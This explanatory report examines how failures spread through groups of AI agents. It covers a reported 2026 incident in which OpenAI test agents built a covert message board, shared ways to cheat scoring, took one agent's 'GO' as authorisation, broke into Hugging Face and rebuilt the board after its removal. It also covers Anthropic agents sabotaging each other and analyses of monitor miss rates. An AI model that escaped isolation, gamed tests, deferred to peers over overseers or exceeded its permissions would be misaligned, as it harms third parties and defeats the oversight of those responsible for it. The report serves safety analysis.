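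But late openings can't explain all the swings, because QQQ, a fund that tracks 100 large Nasdaq-listed companies, also swung sharply even though every Nasdaq stock opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, who worked at the SEC, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused that day. They linked the pauses to heavy trading and to a withdrawal of standing orders much like the one in 2010. In the main sample of 926 ETFs, the quarter with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter with the largest drops in standing orders were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest.

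The strongest predictor of a pause was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. The quarter of funds that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least closely. One possible reason is that investors in a hurry to leave the stock market sell these funds first. If so, many funds paused because of the same rush to sell, not because other securities had halted.

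Gerig and Murphy call their results "not exhaustive". They use pauses only as a sign that a price had moved sharply, so their study can't show whether the pauses made matters worse. Some funds might have fallen further without the pauses.

Comparing the two days doesn't show which kind of pause works best either. In 2010 one market stopped for five seconds, while in 2015 hundreds of securities stopped at different times for at least five minutes each. The difference in outcome could come from the length of the pauses, the number of securities or the state of the market.

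The ETF traders were in a similar position to the alert agent in the simulated bank under the looser blocking rule, which lets an agent keep working when one of its inputs is missing. But the bank has one operator and one rule, while in 2015 several safeguards acted on the same prices, and one could trigger or prolong another. No simulation described here contains safeguards that interact this way across separate markets.

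### July 2026: agents with a shared message board

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to cybersecurity tests that ran many agents at once, each on its own task. Most of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol.

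OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but they all shared an internal store of software packages. Agents began leaving notes in the store, and the notes grew into a message board. The table combines this account with the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One left a note asking for a missing file, and others found such notes and added their own | No response |
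| Late May | Some reached the internet through the store | An internal team noticed, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Their network activity set off an alert | Staff traced it to a test and the message board, and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use of the store caused an outage | Took the store offline and withdrew their access; the later rebuild wiped the board |
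| 7–8 July | Set up a new board | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Received an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |
| 23–25 July | | Shut down the research model and related models |

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, sent three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their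 conclusions.

### What spread over the board

The agents shared technical discoveries, login details and ways to cheat on the tests. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The test set had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents were looking for a general way to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked.

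Goals and permissions spread as well. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Xie and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that false claims spread far more often when they looked like cooperative instructions.

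Some agents acted as hubs. One agent that coordinated much of the work on cheating sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to that agent.

Not every agent went along. Some left the board after reading it, others objected to particular tactics, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that there was no evidence so far of agents trying to report or stop the group. Part of that statement is now out of date, given OpenAI's examples.

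### Contagion or a shared weakness

At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. That percentage can't be used as a transmission rate for agents in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the board were at most about 6% of the total. They had usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Anderson points out that such agents may have been easier to influence, because the others' conduct helped them justify what they were already doing.

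The agents also had training in common. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. It believes the habit came from training in which agents were meant to work together. Many agents could therefore have misbehaved in the same way without any contact with each other.

But contact between agents clearly contributed. Agents used break-in methods that others had found, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join the attack after one agent posted a method that worked. Anderson also describes an agent that cited its peers' actions in its written reasoning as a reason to continue. Most likely, a shared weakness brought agents to the board, and their influence on each other then made their conduct worse. Running the same tasks with and without the board would show how much worse.

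### Which safeguards were in force

The main barrier was isolation, which failed because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package store. A security monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but staff decided to let the test continue.

OpenAI also ran the tests without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

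Both results come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, and by then the company had improved its monitors, knowing what to look for. Someone would also have had to act on an earlier alert. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the simulated bank, a soft flag on a top-tier agent leads to a quarantine only after two days.

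### How the incident ended

No safeguard stopped the attack on Hugging Face. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scoring program. Activity on the board dropped sharply towards the end of 13 July, almost a week before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

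Halting an agent doesn't remove what it has already written to a shared resource. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain control there.

Wiping the board had little lasting effect either, because the agents had a new one within about a day of the tests restarting. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes a similar case on a public website, where for several days a moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while agents created about 400.

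In Xie and colleagues' terms, the board added links between agents, and the wipe cut those links without changing how readily agents adopted each other's plans. But in their experiments, the researchers or the software framework chose the structure of every network. Zhan and colleagues came closer to this case with contaminated agents that kept spawning new tasks, although their system could still record which agent had read which output. No simulation described here has agents that build a forbidden channel and rebuild it after its removal. Any rule that follows the dependency graph would miss such a channel, just as it would miss an undeclared link in the simulated bank.

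### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Two weeks before OpenAI's full account appeared, Anthropic published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study of how agents affect one another. In it, Anthropic warns that agents will soon have more contact with one another in shared codebases and markets, and says that the effects at scale are still very uncertain.

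In one experiment, Anthropic gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions for the same software project, such as converting it to different programming languages. None of the agents knew about the others. When an agent saw changes that undid its work, it assumed someone was obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts and, as Anderson recounts, even used self-copying malware for sabotage.

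In this case, hostile behaviour spread rather than a false claim. Each agent's defence of its own task looked like an attack to the others. This resembled the retaliation in the Grok town, but the agents there knew who their neighbours were. No simulation described here has agents that mistake an unknown colleague for a saboteur. Telling the agents about each other might have prevented some of the conflict, but in the OpenAI incident the trouble grew after agents discovered that other agents were present.

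Agents can also spread a problem by agreeing too readily. *Multiagent AI Systems in Production* (2026), the software company ZenML's summary of the Anthropic study, lists two relevant findings: systemic risk from conformity, and better coordination in newer models such as Sonnet 5. The summary gives no rate of spread to compare with the simulation figures.

Anthropic's models have also behaved like those in the OpenAI incident outside Anthropic's own experiments. Anderson reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs and used accounts that other agents had created. He considers this less serious than the Hugging Face attack, but it makes one company's training less likely to be the only cause of the behaviour.

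Authorised teams are growing to a similar size. To demonstrate its model Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic had more than 1,000 agents spend eight days writing, testing and reviewing code for a prototype operating system, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. The prototype boots, but that doesn't show how many errors the agents passed to each other or which checks caught them.

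## What the simulations can and cannot say about real deployments

None of the simulations described so far forecast a cascade that later happened in a real system. Claims about how far a failure will spread through a particular company's agents need to be tested by forecasting real cascades, but some of the claims based on these simulations don't, because they follow from the definition of a rule or concern only what happens inside the model.

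### Logic, comparisons and forecasts

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The blocking rule stops exactly the descendants of a failed agent | A correct proof, and a real system that meets its assumptions |
| Comparative | A quarantine keeps more healthy work than a full downstream halt | The same agents, tasks and faults under both rules, over many runs |
| Forecast | A failure of this bank's trading agent will affect about six others | Rates of failure, detection and adoption from that bank or a very similar one |

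Narayanan and Nagaraj proved the logical claim in the table, so no experiment could overturn it. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) contains similar theorems about the tools agents use. When a tool degrades, the proposed rule lowers the trust score of every tool connected to it through the dependency graph, and the penalty shrinks with distance. For example, if the starting penalty is 20 points and each step halves it, a tool one step away loses 10 points and a tool two steps away loses 5.

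The paper proves that if two tools degrade at once, the order in which the system handles them doesn't affect the final scores. Each penalty depends only on distance, so every tool loses the same total either way. The designers also wrote the rule so that one wave of penalties can't set off another, a restriction that real faults don't have.

A proof about a mathematical model applies to real agents only if they behave as the model assumes. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this for a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the group. The model assumed that random noise keeps the agents' behaviour spread out, but none of the language-model populations tested behaved that way, at any level of capability.

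A comparison can mislead when the researchers give one side an advantage. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) simulated three invented healthcare organisations over six months, with random events in each run. The paper's own governance framework cut incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. It also outperformed two simpler arrangements, mainly in automatically retiring old agents, enforcing policy and protecting patient data. But the models of the simpler arrangements didn't explicitly include those capabilities, so the result largely follows from how the researchers set up the comparison.

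Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed every event probability, detection rate and adoption curve. Varying these assumptions showed which mattered most. If an organisation stopped halfway through adopting the framework, it lost about 80% of the benefit, which would turn a 60% cut in incidents into a cut of about 12%. A hospital could learn from this that adoption deserves attention, but not how many incidents to expect.

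A statistically significant difference doesn't make such a comparison a forecast. A researcher can make almost any simulated difference significant by running the simulation more times, and the extra runs add no information about hospitals.

### The case for simulation

In their 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for multi-agent systems", mainly because an agent's decisions depend on its history, including earlier messages and changes in its surroundings. An agent may behave quite differently after several rounds than at the start, and nobody can check every possible history by hand with single prompts.

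A simulation also lets researchers cause failures they could never cause in a working bank or hospital. They can cut a communication channel, break a tool or add a malfunctioning agent, then restart from the same point with one thing changed. Rehm's fishery experiment could therefore separate the effect of a reserve from that of voting.

Reid and colleagues also list simplifications that can make results misleading. Researchers often give agents fewer tools than they would have in deployment, clean up their inputs, use game-like tasks, or run simulations only briefly. A more realistic simulation isn't always a better guide. A hospital simulation, for example, may resemble hospitals in general but have too many settings to match to any particular hospital.

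The simulation should use the agents the company plans to deploy, because a new tool or a reworded instruction in effect creates a different agent. Reid and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning and checking whether the group still behaves the same way. A blocking or screening rule that works with only one wording is unlikely to keep working after the first software update.

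### Moving from simulation to deployment

The 2025 report recommends four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more potential harm than the one before:

1. Simple simulations give early clues about how the agents interact.
2. Sandbox tests add realistic constraints but keep the system isolated.
3. A pilot puts the agents to real use on a small scale, with extra safety controls and more human oversight.
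4. Full deployment includes monitoring for known failures and ways to discover unknown ones.

If two stages give different results, the organisation should find out why before it goes further. For example, a quarantine might keep 83% of healthy work in a simulation but only 50% in a sandbox copy of the bank. The sandbox agents may read each other's output more often than the simulated ones did, and the quarantine would then stop more agents in a pilot than the bank had planned for.

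A system can also look better in a pilot than in full deployment. Reid and colleagues warn that people who watch the agents closely may fix coordination problems without recording them, and the problems appear once those people leave.

The report suggests estimating the real failure rate by multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the organisation chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for 10% in deployment. The factor should be larger when the simulation is less well validated. This is a sensible precaution, but the report gives no formula for the factor, so the 10% estimate depends on the organisation's judgment in choosing 5.

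### Missed detections

Most of the rules in the experiments act only after something has detected a failure. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm on a mobile base, with a governance layer that checks each action before it starts and monitors it while it runs. Across 1,000 trials, the monitor missed 38.7% of the violations that occurred during an action. It caught 76% of cases in which an action failed to achieve its intended result, but only 25% of cases in which a person came too close to the robot.

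The researchers' settings mostly determine these rates. Each environment has a sensitivity between 0 and 1, and the monitor detects a violation with roughly that probability. The monitor reacts to a nearby person only when the sensitivity is above 0.7, and only the environment for spaces shared with people is set that high. The 38.7% therefore does not measure how often real robot monitors fail.

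Qin and colleagues recognised that this looked circular, so they varied the monitor's sensitivity. The detection rate rose from zero at a sensitivity of 0 to 40% at 0.5 and 96% at 1. They describe this as a real trade-off, since a more sensitive monitor should raise more false alarms. But they don't report false alarms for these runs. On all three measures they do report, the highest sensitivity did at least as well as any other, so the experiment gives an operator no reason to choose a lower one.

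As an illustration only, suppose the tests in the simulated bank missed failures at the same 38.7% rate. Six agents depend on the trading agent AG-01. If AG-01 failed and every agent that received bad output acted on it, the rule would on average protect 6 × 0.613 = 3.7 of the six and leave 6 × 0.387 = 2.3 contaminated.

No single failure would produce those numbers, though. Whether the rule applies to AG-01 depends on one test, so the system blocks either all six dependents or none. A bank that prepared for two or three contaminated agents would have six in almost 40% of failures.

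Repeating the test might help. If each test has an independent 38.7% chance of missing the failure, two tests will both miss it 15% of the time, and three will all miss it 6% of the time. But if the agent's weakness is reading charts and the test never includes one, every repetition will miss it. An operator therefore needs to know whether the test misses the same failures each time, as well as how many it misses.

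### When the governance layer fails

The software that enforces a rule can also crash, so the operator must decide in advance whether the agents then continue unchecked (failing open) or all stop (failing closed). Qin and colleagues chose to fail closed and acknowledge that this could itself cause failures in time-critical work.

If the governance layer failed closed, it would stop all 17 agents in the simulated bank, while the worst single agent failure blocks only six. If the layer were down in 1% of rounds, an average of 0.17 agents would be stopped per round, compared with the 2.0 that false alarms could stop at a 5% error rate. The average is a poor guide, though, because the bank would lose its trading agent and all its alerts at once.

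Failing open causes contamination only if an agent fails during the outage. That would be rare if the outage and the agent's failure were unrelated, but an attacker could disable the layer first, or one overload could cause both. The bank could also choose whether to fail open or closed for each agent, so that trading stops during an outage while limit-breach alerts continue. The studies described here don't test such a mixed policy.

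An attacker may also turn a safeguard against the system it protects. AgentCity, a blockchain-based design for large groups of agents with different owners, stops an entire job if its monitor freezes agents three times within 20 minutes. Its designers warn that an adversary could provoke three plausible anomalies and shut down honest work. They propose raising the threshold to as many as six freezes for agents with good reputations. This would make the attack harder but also give a trusted agent that has gone wrong more time to do damage.

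The governance layer also includes human reviewers. AgentCity's planned experiments replace them with a program that follows fixed decision rules and has no fatigue or distraction. The designers expect this substitution to overstate how well the system would recover with real people.

### Agents that fail together

Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake without exchanging a message. The document indexer in the simulated bank has no links to other agents, but if a software update damaged the model's ability to read tables, the indexer and the trading agent could still fail on the same day.

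Suppose each of the 17 agents has a 5% chance of failing in a given round. The average is 0.85 failures per round, whether the agents fail independently or together. If they fail independently, five or more fail in about one round in 860. If they share one flaw that affects all of them at once, all 17 fail in one round in 20. A simulation that gives each agent its own random chance of failure will almost never show all 17 failing at once.

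Using different models helps, but perhaps less than operators hope. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Kim of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. By comparison, two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A reviewer that runs on a different model may therefore confirm an error instead of exposing it.

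Operators can look for shared weaknesses before deployment. The 2025 report gives the example of five fraud-detection agents that all receive the same transactions, including kinds of fraud that are new to them. If all five confidently approve the same fraudulent payment, they share a weakness. Measures that compare the agents' wording can miss this, because agents may reach the same wrong conclusion in different words.

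Researchers could also identify shared failures by switching off messages within the group, since those failures would still occur. Screening messages or cutting links would not prevent them.

### Graphs and agents that change

Most of the simulations also fix the dependency graph before the run starts. In a company, people connect new tools and agents create sub-agents, so the real graph stops matching the registered one. OpenAI's agents added a message board that their operator hadn't planned. A figure such as six blocked agents is therefore valid only for the graph as it was when somebody drew it.

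The 2026 Gradient Institute report describes how agents in a shared environment adapt to each other until their common terms and assumptions no longer match the facts. For example, one agent may invent a document, a second may treat it as real, and others may then build on the work of both, though each step looks reasonable given what the agent knows.

Reid and colleagues distinguish this drift from a cascade because it can develop without an initial error. An experiment that plants one false claim and tracks its spread isn't designed to measure drift, and short simulations may end before the drift is large enough to notice. Reid and colleagues recommend regularly checking the agents' facts and terms against an outside source, and marking which shared documents someone has verified.

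Agents may also find ways around a rule over time, as the firms fined for collusion might have done in a longer experiment. Researchers could check for this by reporting the rule's effect in each round, since an average over the whole run can hide a decline.

### Rare, large cascades

Suppose 1% of runs end in a very large cascade. The table gives the chance that a study would never see one.

| Number of runs | Chance of seeing no large cascade |
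|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 40 | 67% |
| 300 | 5% |

SWARM's threshold experiments used five runs per setting, and Rehm used 40 per arrangement. *AI Agent Economics* (2026), a study of whether agents develop trade and mutual support, used 12 simulated worlds of six agents each in its main experiment. The study set its statistical criteria in advance, which guards against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards, but a sample of 12 worlds can still miss rare events.

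Missing rare, large cascades can badly distort the average. For example, if a failure in a system of 1,000 agents usually affects two agents but affects all 1,000 in 1% of runs, the true average is about 12. A study with five runs would probably report an average of 2, and because all five results would be the same, readers would see no sign of the error.

The safety factor doesn't solve this problem, because an observed failure rate of zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. A study with no failures in 40 runs can't rule out a true failure rate of 7%, since a rate that high would still produce 40 clean runs about one time in 20.

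Reid and colleagues recommend provoking rare failures instead of repeating normal runs and waiting for one. For example, testers can give agents contradictory goals or make a tool fail at a critical moment. Such tests can show that a large cascade is possible and whether a rule contains it, but not how often one would happen, because the testers chose the conditions. To estimate that, an operator would still need data on how often such conditions occur in its own system.

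### AgentCity's predictions about scale

Most experiments with live language models use fewer than a dozen agents, while about 1,200 agents used the message board in the OpenAI incident. AgentCity, published in April 2026, describes planned experiments with 50 to 1,000 language-model agents and registers predictions in advance.

In AgentCity, agents vote on how to divide up a job, and software turns the result into contracts on a blockchain. The contracts control who may do what, checks run before an agent's work moves on, and human owners lose money if their agents misbehave. The agents share a limited pool of resources. The designers plan for 60% of the agents to be cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial.

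The main experiment has 200 agents and compares four arrangements: no governance, rules written only into the agents' instructions, enforced contracts, and contracts combined with financial incentives and simulated human review. Each arrangement gets ten runs of 200 rounds. With so few runs, the designers calculate that they can reliably detect only very large differences, of at least 1.5 standard deviations.

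The two predictions about cascades concern a second experiment, which tests groups of 50, 100, 200, 500, 750 and 1,000 agents. The designers predict that the depth of a failure's spread will grow with the square root of the population without governance, but will stay the same at every population size with the full system.

Going from 50 to 1,000 agents is a 20-fold increase, and the square root of 20 is about 4.5. If failures travelled two steps among 50 agents, the prediction for 1,000 agents would be about nine steps without governance and still two steps with full governance.

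These are predictions. When the designers published the plan, the experiments were still under way and the results tables were empty. They had run only small pilots, with five agents and mock contracts, to check that the set-up worked. They don't appear to have published any results since.

Even if both predictions come true, a cascade of constant depth can still be large. In a star network of 1,000 agents, a bad output from the hub can reach the other 999 in one step. The experiment would need to report how many agents each failure affected and how many failures the safeguards stopped.

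Whether the depth stays constant may depend on why the checks miss errors. If agents work in a chain and the check at each handoff misses 38.7% of errors, the rate from the robot simulation, the average depth depends on whether the misses are independent. If they are, an error passes an average of 0.387 + 0.387² + 0.387³ + … handoffs, or about 0.6 however long the chain is. But if an error that gets past the first check gets past all of them, the average is 0.387 times the number of handoffs, which is 3.9 in a chain with ten handoffs and 39 in a chain with 100.

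Shared models make the second case more likely. AgentCity plans to use one main model for most runs and a second model for a subset, and it warns that detection gets worse when agents checking each other's work share a model. It also states that the detection rates it assumes for its monitor are estimates, not measurements.

The plan has another problem at small scales. Halfway through a run, a shock adds 15 adversarial agents and removes 20 high-reputation ones. In a group of 50, the designers calculate that adversaries would then make up 23 of 65 agents, or 35%, slightly above the one-third limit above which their guarantees fail. But they don't subtract the 20 removed agents. If none of those 20 is an adversary, the share is 23 of 45, or 51%.

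In a group of 1,000, the same shock leaves adversaries at only about 17%. The smallest groups would therefore face a much harsher test, and failures might spread further in them for that reason alone. This could hide some of the predicted growth in ungoverned groups. Keeping the shares of new adversaries and removed agents the same at every group size would avoid this.

The scaling experiment also tests only two conditions, no governance and the full system. If failures spread less under the full system at 1,000 agents, the experiment won't show whether the contracts, the financial penalties or the reviewers caused the reduction.

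### What a study should report

A result is easier to apply elsewhere if readers can tell how the researchers counted failures. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 runs per group in which the predicted effect appeared in a judge's scores but vanished when the researchers compared the agents' work with the correct answers, because both groups had submitted equally accurate data. The researchers had preregistered the judge's score as their measure, so preregistration alone didn't protect them from a misleading result. Reid and colleagues advise checking any language-model judge against human ratings, and rechecking it whenever the task, the agents' models or the communication graph changes.

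For a study of cascades, the most useful details would be:

- The dependency graph, including any links that agents could create during the run.
- The number of contaminated and stopped agents in every run, with the largest cascade as well as the average.
- Results for the same agents with no rule, and with no seed failure.
- The share of real failures that the detector missed, the share of healthy agents that it flagged, and whether it missed the same failures repeatedly.
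- Which agents shared a model, and how many failed when they couldn't exchange messages.
- What the agents did when the governance software was unavailable.
- How much usable work the system completed, and what that work cost.

With these details, an operator could replace the study's graph and error rates with its own and recalculate the result. The operator could then write down a forecast before starting a pilot, such as "a failure of the trading agent will stop six agents and contaminate none", and compare it with what happens. If the pilot stopped nine agents, the operator would know to look for three links missing from the graph or healthy agents the detector flagged by mistake.
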